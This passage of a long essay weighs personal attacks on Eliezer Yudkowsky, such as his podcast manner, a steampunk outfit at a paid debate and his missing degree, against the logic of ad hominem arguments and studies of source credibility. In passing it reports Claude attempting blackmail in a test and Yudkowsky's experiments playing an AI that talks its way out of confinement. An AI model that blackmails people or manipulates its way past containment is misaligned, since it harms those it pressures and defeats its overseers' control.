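One listener described the kind of behavior Marantz may have meant by petulance. In May 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on EconTalk, an economics podcast hosted by Russ Roberts. The listener, who was "mostly convinced" by Yudkowsky's case for doom, called the conversation a "train wreck" in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a thread on the discussion site The Motte. By this account, Roberts gave Yudkowsky an easy opening by asking why AIs would kill everyone. Yudkowsky told Roberts to explain why they wouldn't, so that he could pick the explanation apart. Much the same thing happened a couple more times. Roberts ended the interview unconvinced,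 and the listener was sure that newcomers had taken Yudkowsky for a crank.

The listener advised Yudkowsky to prepare a five-minute explanation in words that an ordinary member of Congress knows, and to practise it on people who have never heard of him. The listener also thought Yudkowsky had done much better with Dwarkesh Patel, who knew more and asked better questions. If that's right, Yudkowsky's impatience depends a good deal on who is asking. This is awkward for someone trying to reach the general public, because they will ask the same kinds of questions as Roberts.

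One of the less constructive commenters in the thread joked that a cunning AI would discredit its opponents by promoting an embarrassing figurehead for their movement.

*A dialogue with myself concerning Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a personal essay that someone reposted on LessWrong after Yudkowsky's TIME article, complains about his despair. The writer, who spent their twenties among rationalists, presents the argument as a conversation between three inner voices called Red, Blue and Yellow. Red says Yudkowsky is trying to save the world with "fear and paranoia and despair", and that people should listen to the emotion behind his airstrike proposal instead of debating it at face value. Blue says such proposals make people either laugh at him or hoard computer chips. Yellow starts to point out that none of this is a counterargument, and Red tells Yellow to shut up.

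Yellow is right, though the gloom can harm readers. One commenter thanked the person who reposted the essay, because Yudkowsky's writings had left them paralysed with fear. A false alarm that does this to people is cruel, but a true one might do it too, so readers' distress doesn't show whether the warning is true.

Critics who find Yudkowsky arrogant tend to cite his writing. In the autobiography that Watkins draws on for his New Statesman essay, Yudkowsky describes outsmarting his teachers and reading books meant for adults as a child. Many clever children do the same, but most learn not to mention it.

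Even friendly viewers disagree about whether his speech is unusual. One commenter wrote under the reposted essay, "Notice how oddly he talks", and suspected this was connected to his spotting the danger early. Another had watched him several times, including on Bankless, and hadn't noticed anything odd. This viewer said he was smart and articulate, which is uncommon but not odd.

### The $10,000 debate

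In spring 2026 an anonymous Twitter user who called himself the director of an AI lab offered $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and shares Yudkowsky's fears, agreed to moderate. Shapira put the debate on his personal YouTube channel and deliberately kept it separate from the podcast, though people usually call it a Doom Debates episode.

In *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, a livestream on 1 May, Shapira (2026) said that the money was already in escrow and that Yudkowsky only had to turn up to get it. Shapira did not think Yudkowsky was doing it for the money, since his time is worth more than that and the movement has billionaires in it. He thought Yudkowsky wanted challengers to be able to prove they were serious, and that $10,000 was a good threshold. Shapira and his producer then spent several minutes trying to identify the challenger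 from a screenshot of his phone, but could only guess that he was rich and lived in Europe. The challenger had described himself as an "AI lab director", and the audience had no way to check this.

Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit with a hat and goggles, in a style that mixes Victorian dress with science-fiction machinery. The challenger began by announcing that he forfeited, then spent most of the next fifty minutes complaining that Yudkowsky's language could get AI researchers killed. The fear had some basis, because someone had recently thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Yudkowsky condemned violence against researchers more than once. The challenger also thought the payment gave him some legal hold over what Yudkowsky could say about AI companies. He shouted, swore and interrupted, Yudkowsky interrupted him back, and they hardly discussed whether AI will kill everyone.

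On 8 May, Shapira discussed the event with *Doom Debates!* viewers. The running order has six minutes on "Why Yud Wore Steampunk" and five on the legal theory. It also includes a YouTube viewer's verdict, "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", and the news that Yudkowsky wanted a second round.

In *Please Be Serious*, a LessWrong user from Florida who also thinks AI could end humanity begged Yudkowsky to "please stop making public appearances" and suggested that Soares make them instead. The user argued that well-known people become choosier about whom they appear with because their reputations become worth protecting, but that Yudkowsky had lent his reputation to a farce while dressed for a comic convention. A speaker with great charisma and impeccable credentials might get away with that, the user wrote, but Yudkowsky has neither. The user also thanked him for helping to build the field and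 hoped he would keep writing.

Several people defended him. One said that he is a charismatic and experienced speaker, and that founding a big AI non-profit and writing a well-known book are far more selective credentials than a college degree. The same person guessed that he would rank in the top tenth of the population for public speaking and offered to bet on it. Another thought that his lack of schooling and his outfit both showed an original mind. A third told the Floridian that defending AI-written prose and decorating posts with AI images also made the movement look unserious. The Floridian answered that blog posts are not public appearances.

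### Does it lose him listeners?

Nobody in the discussion denied that the outfit was strange, but people disagreed about whether it did any harm. There is little evidence that it does.

The Floridian wrote that major news outlets had focused on Yudkowsky's fashion sense, but cited only one article, which the Floridian had not read in full because of a paywall. The article had a picture of him in the sparkly hat, and he had called it a "smear article".

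The other evidence was a poll on r/samharris, a Reddit forum for followers of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. It asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, and 300 of the 571 voters, or 53%, said no. One of his defenders thought winning over nearly half was an achievement for someone with such an alarming message. The Floridian replied that the poll had asked only about taking him seriously, which people can do without agreeing with him. The Floridian takes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig fairly seriously, for instance, while rejecting his arguments for God.

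The distinction is fair, but the poll is still weak evidence. Its voters were self-selected followers of one podcaster. The question did not mention clothes, and there was no comparable poll about Soares or anyone else. The Floridian also used the poll to show that people had doubted Yudkowsky before much of the media scrutiny began, which makes it hard to blame the doubts on that scrutiny. If the poll is "the best evidence we have", as the Floridian maintained, there is very little evidence. An experiment that changed only the speaker's appearance would provide far better evidence.

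Yudkowsky's own experience is not a reliable guide to how people react to his clothes either, because people usually comment on a strange outfit only if they like it. One commenter on *How to Dress to Improve Your Epistemics*, a LessWrong post in favour of unconventional clothes, recalled dressing strangely for years and getting almost nothing but compliments, some from strangers in the street. Then an acquaintance admitted to having assumed, on first sight, that something was wrong with the commenter. On the internet, negative reactions can be overrepresented instead, because people enjoy mocking a hat but nobody posts to say that they watched an interview and had no problem with the speaker's clothes.

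One person with "no love for Yudkowsky" defended the costume as a tactic, comparing him to Richard Stallman, the famously eccentric founder of the free software movement. That movement campaigns for programs that anyone may study and change. While its respectable intellectuals reached people who trust men in suits, Stallman attracted the outliers. The defender argued that Yudkowsky is also good at attracting outliers, who have been unusually effective at spreading his ideas, and that a movement does better with many targeted appeals than with one broad one. The Floridian saw little point in a special appeal to steampunk enthusiasts.

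Stallman's case shows that a movement can survive a strange founder, but not that his strangeness helped. A programmer who disliked Stallman could still run his software and see that it worked. Yudkowsky has nothing like that to offer, so his listeners have to rely more on their impression of him.

Another commenter suggested that people are fed up with polished professionals trained to sell nonsense, so a little silly fun might do no harm. The commenter admitted to having no proof but would have bet on it. The idea is plausible, but it supports wearing casual clothes, such as an old jumper, rather than goggles. The Floridian replied along these lines, saying that people back home would forgive casual clothes but would find this outfit distracting.

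Tone may matter as much as dress. A commenter on the reposted essay posted the transcript of a video by a YouTube presenter called Beau, who studies his audience figures minute by minute. Beau said that about 90% of viewers typically stay through the main part of a video, but the figure sometimes drops to 70% or below, and he can always find an emotionally charged word at the exact moment it drops. After he softened his language, he began to get messages from people who had changed their minds, whereas earlier messages had come only from people who agreed with him. He called this evidence anecdotal. Yudkowsky could soften his language only so far, because his message is that everyone will die.

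Yudkowsky's conduct, rather than his clothes, has put some people off. One forum user described a brother who had decided the whole subject was not worth his time because Yudkowsky struck him as alarmist and "culty". The brother's main examples were Yudkowsky's secrecy about experiments in which he played an AI talking its way out of confinement, and his handling of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it.

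*Please Be Serious* also quotes Yudkowsky's reason for not changing. If it ever started to look like "the difference between death and life", he wrote, then perhaps he would change, but he would more likely just withdraw from public view. The quotation doesn't show what "it" refers to. The Floridian took him to mean that humanity is probably doomed anyway, so his reputation hardly matters and he "might as well grab that cash". Yudkowsky is certainly pessimistic enough to think so, but in the quoted words he claims only that his clothes don't look like the thing that will decide whether people live or die. If they ever did, he says, he would probably do what the post asks of him.

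Still, someone who thinks everyone is going to die should presumably want even a small gain in persuasiveness, and ordinary clothes are cheap. A defender agreed that normal clothes would help slightly, and would want them for a meeting with the president, but answered that people don't have to be saints. The defender thought a tired man over 40 who expects the world to end could wear his goggles to an unimportant debate, which had 17,000 views at the time. The Floridian replied that the video is public, and anyone who wants to make the man look like an unqualified grifter can now point to it.

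One commenter on The Motte had already concluded that the whole thing was a grift to attract rich donors and that Yudkowsky probably did not believe what he said. His clothes are poor evidence for this. A man seeking rich donors might be expected to dress more carefully, although Sam Bankman-Fried was very successful for a time while wearing ill-fitting T-shirts.

### Can his manner count against the claim?

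Yudkowsky's hats are evidence against AI doom only if people who are wrong about AI wear such hats more often than people who are right. Nobody has shown this, and it would be surprising if it were true. At most, his outfits suggest that he cares less than other people about approval, which could equally help him say something true but unpopular or keep saying something false after sensible people have told him to stop.

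*How to Dress to Improve Your Epistemics* argues that the way you dress can help you think better. To think better than average you have to be willing to disagree with people, and each new disagreement carries a smaller social penalty if everyone already expects you to be unconventional. One sceptical commenter replied that you might merely swap a bias towards fitting in for a bias towards seeming cool. Another said that people hesitate to argue with someone who looks confident and high in status, and kept a large seal plushie on the office desk to encourage disagreement. This second worry is more serious for Yudkowsky, since he has admirers who might be slow to tell him he is wrong.

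How he argues is more informative than how he dresses. If he sounded equally certain about everything, a listener could learn nothing from his certainty about AI. If he never answered good objections, a listener could suspect that he had no answers. Rudeness is not evidence that he does either.

In the $10,000 debate, Yudkowsky said that transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, are merely matrix multiplications. The challenger objected that they involve other operations too, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. He also volunteered that he had been wrong to think politicians were dumber than chief executives. But when the challenger asked whether his own work might lead to AI killing everyone, he said he did not see that as a significant possibility. That answer was too quick. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with helping to get both DeepMind and OpenAI started, and Yudkowsky could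 have disputed the credit or explained why it didn't matter. He may have lost patience with the challenger by then.

His record with more serious critics is also mixed. After the Bankless interview, an alignment researcher posted a long rebuttal of what he had said. Yudkowsky replied that it was "kinda long" and asked which part was strongest, so that he could test a sample. He also wondered why anyone would answer a simplified podcast when he had made the case in more detail elsewhere. One reader, who had often heard his community complain that nobody engages with its ideas, was indignant. The manner of this reply probably lost him more goodwill than any hat he has worn. Asking for the best objection is a reasonable way for a busy man to save time, but it's a poor way to treat somebody who has just done the work of engaging.

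The EconTalk interview had a similar fault. Yudkowsky made Roberts argue first, which could show that Roberts had no good reason for confidence but did not give the audience a reason to expect disaster. A listener could fairly say that Yudkowsky failed to make his case that day, but would have to look at the book and the essays before saying that he has no case. A smoother performance would not have settled the matter either, because fluency in debate is a doubtful guide to expertise.

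### Is it an injustice?

Some defenders of his clothes think the criticism is unfair as well as irrelevant. One said that telling others how to dress, whom to talk to or how to live always feels "authoritarian". Another compared asking him to dress normally with asking a gay person to hide their sexuality to please the public.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice helps to test this comparison. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, she defines it as a hearer's prejudice leading them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central cases involve prejudice about social identity, such as race or sex. In her main example, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury in Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black, although the evidence shows that he is telling the truth. Prejudice of this kind affects a person in every part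 of life, including work and school. Fricker also recognises incidental cases, where a prejudice does harm in only one setting, as when a journal's referees are dogmatically against some research method. She doesn't count an honest mistake about a speaker as testimonial injustice if no prejudice caused it.

Mockery of the hat is at most an incidental case of prejudice. The online joke treats men in fedoras as a type that people despise, and a viewer who stops listening to Yudkowsky for that reason is being prejudiced. But the contempt doesn't affect how he is treated elsewhere, such as at the bank. The Floridian laughed at the comparison with sexuality, and pointed out that he has worn normal clothes before and that preferences in clothing are much less deep-seated.

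That answer works for a golden hat, but whether someone chose their clothes is not quite the right test. A Sikh man could take off his turban, but a jury that disbelieved him for wearing it would plainly be committing testimonial injustice. The turban, unlike steampunk goggles, marks him as belonging to a group that faces prejudice in many parts of life.

His face and voice are a harder case. People do not choose their natural expressions or speech rhythm, and changing either takes long practice, if it is possible at all. A viewer who believes Yudkowsky less because he grimaces is judging him on something that he may not control and that has no bearing on AI. If people with unusual expressions or speech are less likely to be believed wherever they go, this comes close to Fricker's central cases. His impatience with Roberts is different because he could have answered the question, so listeners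 can hold it against him as a communicator without injustice.

Another difficulty in applying Fricker's idea to Yudkowsky is that testimonial injustice means getting less credibility than one deserves, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about how much he deserves. One commenter on The Motte thought he gets too much, writing that people put up with an unscientific argument because he is so smart, "or at least comes off as being so smart". The same manner may put off some viewers and lead others to trust him.

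## When is an attack on the speaker a fallacy?

A fallacy is an argument that seems better than it is. When Yudkowsky's defenders call a remark about his schooling or his goggles ad hominem, they usually mean that it is a fallacy, and often they are right. But some personal attacks are reasonable. Barristers routinely question the honesty of witnesses, and a jury should consider whether a witness has lied under oath before. Whether a personal attack is a bad argument depends on what the critic concludes from it and how much the audience was relying on the speaker's word.

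### Types of personal attack

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry describes three types of ad hominem that logicians commonly recognise. One is the abusive ad hominem, which rejects a view because the person who holds it has some bad quality. In the entry's example, someone dismisses Thompson's plan for the wetlands because the police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence, though her plan may still be excellent. Watkins's remark that Yudkowsky "is not a serious person" and the jokes about Yudkowsky's hats are abusive in this sense if a reader takes them as reasons to reject AI doom. The term also covers a true and civil remark, such as "He has no degree", when a critic rejects AI doom because of it.

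A circumstantial ad hominem is a claim that someone holds a position because of self-interest rather than evidence. In the encyclopedia's example, a study by factory owners finds that their pollution is within the law. People may reject the study as self-serving, although it could be sound.

People who warn about AI make this kind of attack too. Kelsey Piper reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Argument and agrees with about half of it. She writes of the AI companies that "a bunch of people are getting absurdly rich while risking your lives". She says their chief executives tell investors they will build superintelligence, then assure Congress that everything is fine and regulation would be premature. She leaves open whether they are lying to investors, lying to Congress or sincerely believing whatever is convenient at the time. The commenter on The Motte made the same kind of attack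 on Yudkowsky by calling his warnings a grift to attract rich donors.

The third type is tu quoque, Latin for "you too", which rejects advice because the adviser does not follow it. Altman's tribute could be used to make this reply to Yudkowsky, who says nobody should build superintelligence but helped DeepMind find its first major investor. The same reply can be made against the companies. Piper cites a June 2025 essay in which Altman listed solving the alignment problem as the first step towards a good outcome. She found no sign in it that OpenAI would do this before building superintelligence.

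An inconsistency of this kind sometimes has an innocent explanation. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, discusses a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. When the child says, "You smoke yourself," the parent can answer that nicotine is addictive, which is a reason never to start. Yudkowsky can likewise say that he changed his mind after founding an institute in 2000 to bring the Singularity about. That doesn't explain the introduction to Thiel in 2010 so well, since he had been worried about superintelligence for years by then. He would have to add that he still had some hope of a safe outcome. Company leaders have an explanation too, since according to Piper some of them think superintelligence is inevitable and would rather build it themselves than leave it to somebody else.

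The terms vary from writer to writer. The philosopher Douglas Walton used "circumstantial" for a clash between what people argue and what they do, which many textbooks would call tu quoque. Walton (2009), in *Ad Hominem Arguments*, first published in 1998, treats bias as a separate type and adds another, poisoning the well, which means attacking someone before the audience has formed an opinion. Scientific American gives the example of reminding people that Tom Cruise is a Scientologist before they see his new film. A reader who first sees Yudkowsky described as "a fan fiction author", in Gyges's phrase, may judge his argument before hearing it.

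### Three conclusions from the same facts

Sorting an attack into one of these types does not show whether it is a fallacy. For that, one has to look at the conclusion. Take the missing degree, since nobody disputes it. The critic starts from two premises:

- Yudkowsky argues for AI doom.
- Yudkowsky has no degree.

From these, the critic might draw any of three conclusions:

- So the claim is false.
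- So his argument is bad.
- So do not believe it on his word.

It is a fallacy to conclude that Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AI could cause human extinction is false because he has no degree. Aikin (2025) writes in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* that a statement does not become true or false because of the character of the person asserting it. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a doctorate, also fears that AI could cause human extinction, and the truth of the claim can't depend on which of them makes it. The inference would need another premise, such as that people without degrees are always wrong about AI, which hardly anyone believes.

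The inference "so his argument is bad" fails for a similar reason. If a professor of computer science copied out Yudkowsky's argument word for word, each step would be as strong or as weak as before. Konstantinou's objection, that having some reason to want power is not the same as wanting all of it, would apply to the copy too. Aikin points out that in formal logic, if an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, insulting the speaker can't make it invalid and the speaker's expertise can't make it more valid.

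The same rule applies to Yudkowsky's opponents. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, so they have a financial reason to play down the danger. But that motive doesn't affect the strength of their argument that gradient descent gives developers finer control than evolution had.

The conclusion "So do not believe it on his word" is different, because the speaker's word is the evidence. If a stranger in a bar says we might all die and gives no reasons, the listener has only his word to go on, so it is sensible to ask whether he knows anything about AI. The conclusion still needs two further premises. The listener must be relying on Yudkowsky's word, and his lack of a degree must make that word less reliable on this subject. It probably does, a little, for a listener who knows nothing else about him. A listener who also knows about his academic chapters, or the space that Russell and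 Norvig's textbook gives his ideas, has better evidence of his competence than whether he has a degree.

Aikin says that people who take someone's word need that person to be competent, sincere and fair to the other side. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, a paper on political persuasion, describes a simpler model in which credibility combines expertise (the ability to give accurate information) with trustworthiness (the intention to give it). Critics of Yudkowsky's schooling are questioning his expertise, and those who call him a grifter are questioning his honesty. Evidence for one charge doesn't support the other. Unlike Yudkowsky, the chief executives in Piper's review are not doubted on expertise, since everyone accepts that they know what is going on in their laboratories, but they have a financial incentive, worth billions, not to tell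 Congress. Wearing a golden hat is not evidence about a speaker's expertise, honesty or fairness.

Walton recommends asking whether there is good evidence for a personal attack, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the critic wants the audience to reject the claim outright, even if there is other evidence for it, or only to give less weight to the speaker's support for it. When a parent who smokes argues against smoking, the child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to conclude that the argument is worthless, since the parent might have medical evidence of what smoking does to the lungs.

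Some philosophers are more accepting of personal attacks. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, says that they serve to raise a doubt about whether the other side is arguing in good faith, and that this is not a fallacy so long as the doubt is provisional. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, disputes the textbook view that such a fallacy exists at all. One can agree with both and still think it is a bad inference, whatever it is called, to conclude that AI doom is false because the person warning of it has no degree.

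Critics seldom state their conclusion. A cautious reader may take Ball's "Harry Potter fanfiction – yes, really" to mean that Yudkowsky is not an authority on machine learning. Another may take it to mean that warnings of extinction are nonsense, and Ball need not defend that inference because he never made it.

C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the related habit of assuming that someone is wrong and explaining why he holds his view without first showing that it is false. A reader who has not asked whether AI doom is false could do this with Watkins's theory that Yudkowsky is really writing about death.

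### When the speaker has given reasons

On Aikin's view, Yudkowsky's character should in principle stop mattering once he has published his reasons, because the point of giving an argument is that listeners need not take the speaker's word for it. But Aikin also describes several ways in which listeners still depend on the speaker.

A long chain of reasoning can look more rigorous than it is. Aikin admits that he has read work where he was more confident that the writer had chosen the technical vocabulary to get the desired result than that the reasoning was sound. A reader who can't check every step has reason to be cautious if the writer has a habit of choosing terms this way.

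An attack on the speaker can also be relevant because the speaker may have left something out. Many good arguments can be weakened by new information. Aikin writes that if you see young adults carrying book bags on a campus, you can reasonably infer that they are students, but less so once you notice their visitor badges. The case for AI doom is an argument of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in their online appendix that Claude attempted blackmail in a test. A reader who does not follow the field doesn't know what contrary test results they could have mentioned, and so has to trust them to have chosen fairly.

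Aikin also thinks listeners should be more careful with an argument when the person making it would not suffer if it were wrong. This applies more to people who say AI is safe and stand to make money from it than to Yudkowsky, who expects to die with everyone else. He has less to lose from a false alarm, though. If governments halted AI needlessly, most of the harm would fall on people who might have benefited from it.

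Facts about a speaker don't show that his argument is bad, but some of them do show that it may be weaker than it looks. A pattern of ignoring strong objections would be one such fact. Aikin observes that bad breath is irrelevant, and steampunk goggles are too.

### Yudkowsky on argument and authority

In his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, published on 14 December 2007, Yudkowsky asked why knowing a good argument makes its author's credentials matter much less.

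He imagines a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising statement about rocks and gives no reasons. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising one. Arthur thinks Barry is 90% likely to be right and Charles 10%. Then David and Ernie each make a surprising statement about physics. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie gives a feeble one, and each says his explanation is the best he can give anyone. Arthur thinks David is 90% likely to be right and Ernie 10%.

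Authority and argument seem to matter equally until Arthur learns more. Once Barry and Charles both produce full technical cases that are equally good, and Arthur looks up the references and finds that they hold, Barry's fame matters very little. But when Arthur asks David and Ernie about their credentials and learns that they are much the same, David's statement is still far more plausible than Ernie's, whether both are physicists or neither is.

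Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and also knowing that it is night doesn't change it. Night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler, so once you know about the sprinkler, the time is irrelevant, which is called screening off.

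Expert opinion works in the same way, at least when things go well. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts who see the evidence come to believe the claim. Learning that an expert believes something is therefore a sign that good evidence exists somewhere. If you have all the evidence in front of you, you no longer need the sign. Yudkowsky writes this as an equation:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

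The upright bar means "given". The probability that the claim is true, given both the argument and the expert's belief, is the same as its probability given the argument alone.

Yudkowsky attached two conditions to that equation, and they apply to anyone who quotes it to end discussion of his degree. The listener must know enough to understand the argument, since otherwise the speaker is only "uttering mystical syllables". The argument must also be complete, which he conceded it hardly ever is: "In practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority."

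Yudkowsky gave two reasons for this. A good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and studying the supporting evidence can't make up for missing it. Judging how strong a step in an argument is may also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He compared himself with E. T. Jaynes, a physicist famous for his work on probability. If they said exactly the same thing about probability, people should believe Jaynes slightly more, because he had fifty more years of experience. This advantage is small, and a better argument easily outweighs it. Yudkowsky wrote that "algebra trumps authority" in the case of a minor mistake he had found in one of Jaynes's books.

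One reader of the essay raised the further difficulty that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another said that people are bad at telling whether they know enough to follow a technical argument, as opponents of evolution frequently show. This is a serious problem for a popular book about AI, because a reader can find every page clear and still have no idea what a specialist would object to.

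Even mathematicians give some weight to who made an argument. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes an experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed undergraduates and research mathematicians an informal argument that the decimal digits of pi contain a million sevens in a row.

Some participants learned that the argument came from Tim Gowers, a prominent mathematician, and others saw it without a name. Researchers and the other participants both found it more persuasive with his name on it, and the difference was statistically significant among the researchers. One participant explained that a reputable mathematician would presumably mention any counterevidence he knew of. Yudkowsky's first reason for not ignoring authority is the same.

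The argument for AI doom can't be checked the way algebra can, because much of it rests on analogies and on judgements about what training does to a network. Yudkowsky has never trained a network as a researcher in the way his critics have. By the standard of his own essay, a listener who can follow only part of the argument may fairly count that against him, but one who has worked through all of it should discuss the argument itself.

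### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a personal attack can achieve. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real speaker.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

A speaker with strong credentials now asserts the claim without giving reasons. The listener thinks such a person would be four times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, so the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. For a speaker without credentials, the listener uses a factor of only 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

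Next, a critic discredits the speaker completely by showing that he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. His word now has a factor of 1, so the listener returns to 10% but has no reason to go lower. To push the figure below 10%, the critic would have to show that the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false, as a skilled liar might be. The villagers in Aesop's fable had good reason to ignore the boy who cried wolf, but his lies did not make a wolf any less likely to come.

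Now suppose the speaker gives an argument, and the listener checks it fully and finds that it multiplies the odds by 3. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%, whoever the speaker is. If the listener can check only part of it, the speaker's credentials still multiply the odds by a further 1.5, because an expert is less likely to have missed something in the unchecked part. The odds are then 4.5 to 9, or 33%, for the credentialed speaker and still 25% for the other.

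| What the listener has to go on | Speaker with credentials | Speaker without credentials |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion | 31% | 14% |
| An assertion from a fully discredited speaker | 10% | 10% |
| An argument, fully checked | 25% | 25% |
| An argument, partly checked | 33% | 25% |

Someone with few credentials lends a claim little credibility, so an attack on them can remove very little. Discrediting the expert lowers the claim's credibility by 21 percentage points, but discrediting the other speaker lowers it by only 4. A listener who already knows that Yudkowsky has no degree has taken that into account, and should not discount his claims again each time a critic brings it up.

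Checking the argument also raises the listener's estimate from 14% to 25% when the speaker has no credentials, but lowers it from 31% to 25% when the speaker is an expert, because the expert's word had led the listener to expect better reasons than they then found. The speaker without credentials should therefore be the one who most wants people to check.

If the listener's original 10% came partly from Yudkowsky, perhaps through friends who had read him, then discrediting him should lower that figure too.

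These percentages are all far from Yudkowsky's own. Going from 10% to 99.5% means multiplying the odds by nearly 1,800. Nobody's word about the future is strong enough evidence for that, whether or not they have a doctorate, so anyone who shares his confidence needs to base it on the arguments.

Some psychologists have used Bayes's rule to rethink what a fallacy is. Traditional accounts of argument leave out how reliable the source is, according to Hahn, Harris and Corner in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, whereas a Bayesian account can include it. On this approach, an argument's strength depends on its content as well as its form. For example, "he has never trained a neural network" is evidence about Yudkowsky's grasp of machine learning, but "he wears goggles" is not. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports that recent Bayesian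 work finds facts about the source to be real evidence in a broad range of circumstances.

Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, tested this approach against a rival theory. The rival theory is that people follow rules of fair discussion, much like a court's rules of evidence, so an attack that breaks the rules should not change their beliefs. An earlier experiment, which asked people how reasonable such attacks were, had seemed to support it. Bhatia and Oaksford ran a version that measured how far people's beliefs changed, and the rival theory could not explain the results. People were extremely sensitive to whether the information about a speaker was relevant evidence. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that television viewers will ignore irrelevant details such as a speaker's hat.

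### Setting the author aside

Piper gives an example of judging a claim without considering who made it. She breaks the book into three stated premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost certainly want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. She then finds two more premises that the book relies on but barely defends, that nobody can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

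She accepts that a superintelligence could defeat us, but prefers her own reason to the book's. She argues that small children cannot outwit their parents because they don't know what gives them away, such as superglue all over their hands. She was uncertain both before and after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants so that it does not kill us. In the terms of the worked example, that part of the argument had a factor of about 1 for her. She also thinks most people who disagree intelligently with Yudkowsky have in mind a much better version of ChatGPT, without long-term goals. Yet she concludes that no company should be trying to build superintelligence.

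Critics could use this analysis whether they thought Yudkowsky a fool or a genius, and it is more useful than anything Ball or Watkins wrote about the fan fiction. But Piper could do it because she knows the subject and has been arguing with Yudkowsky for years. Readers who accept her verdict without opening the book must therefore decide whether to trust her. She seems to realise this, since she tells them in a note, "I know Eliezer Yudkowsky; I like him", which is what they would want to know about a reviewer.

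She treats the chief executives differently, discussing their money and contradictory statements at length. This is fair, because Yudkowsky had given her a book full of arguments to examine, while an executive who assures Congress that everything is fine gives it little to go on except his word. Her criticism would become a fallacy only if she concluded that AI must be dangerous because the people who deny the danger are rich.

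### If that is all they have

Defenders sometimes go beyond calling an attack irrelevant and treat it as a sign that the critics have nothing better. Aikin describes the reasoning, which is that critics with good objections would have used them instead of insults, so their case must be weak. A bolder version adds that the defenders' own case must therefore be strong.

It could be reasonable to infer from insults that no better objection exists if the insults came from the best-informed critics after a long search for one. The inference fails in Yudkowsky's case because many people, including Konstantinou as well as Barnett and colleagues, have offered better objections. Someone who only mocks Yudkowsky's hat may not have read them.

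Aikin also warns that people are poor judges of which personal attacks are relevant. Just as sports fans watching a rough match see more fouls by the other team, people in an argument tend to find their own side's attacks relevant and the other side's fallacious. Anyone who thinks it decisive that Altman's company needs investors but irrelevant that Yudkowsky's institute needs donors, or the reverse, should suspect this bias in themselves. Aikin advises avoiding personal attacks when there is other evidence to use, even though some of them are relevant. Critics who can read the book and answer it can easily do this, but a listener who cannot follow the argument may have little to go on except the speaker.

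## Do attacks on the speaker change what audiences believe?

A bad argument can still persuade people. Ball's joke about fan fiction could put a reader off Yudkowsky even if it proves nothing. No published experiment seems to have measured how such remarks affect opinions of AI doom, but psychologists have tested similar attacks on scientists and found that some do a lot of damage and others hardly any.

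### Bad training and bad motives

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked 439 psychology students to judge scientific claims. The researchers invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that nobody would have firm opinions about them. In one, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma says that a chemical in Gold Bond foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

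Each student rated 12 of these claims, mixed in with 12 decoys, from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Six of the claims stood alone, and the other six were each followed by a sentence making a different kind of criticism. Other students saw the same claims in other pairings, so the researchers could compare each rating of a criticised claim with that claim's average rating when it stood alone. The researchers told students to rate whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist.

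The researchers then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The table gives the average change in points, and negative numbers mean people believed the claim less. Its wording comes from the foot powder example, but the averages cover all 12 claims.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
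| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The company that makes the powder has paid him for years | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| His degree is from a university with very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The first four criticisms made people believe the claim less, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The last two had no statistically significant effect in either group. The researchers had expected people to care most about flaws in the research itself, but learning that a company paid the scientist reduced belief as much as learning that his study was flawed. The researchers suggest that people distinguish between a scientist's ability and his honesty or goodwill, and that attacks on ability do less damage.

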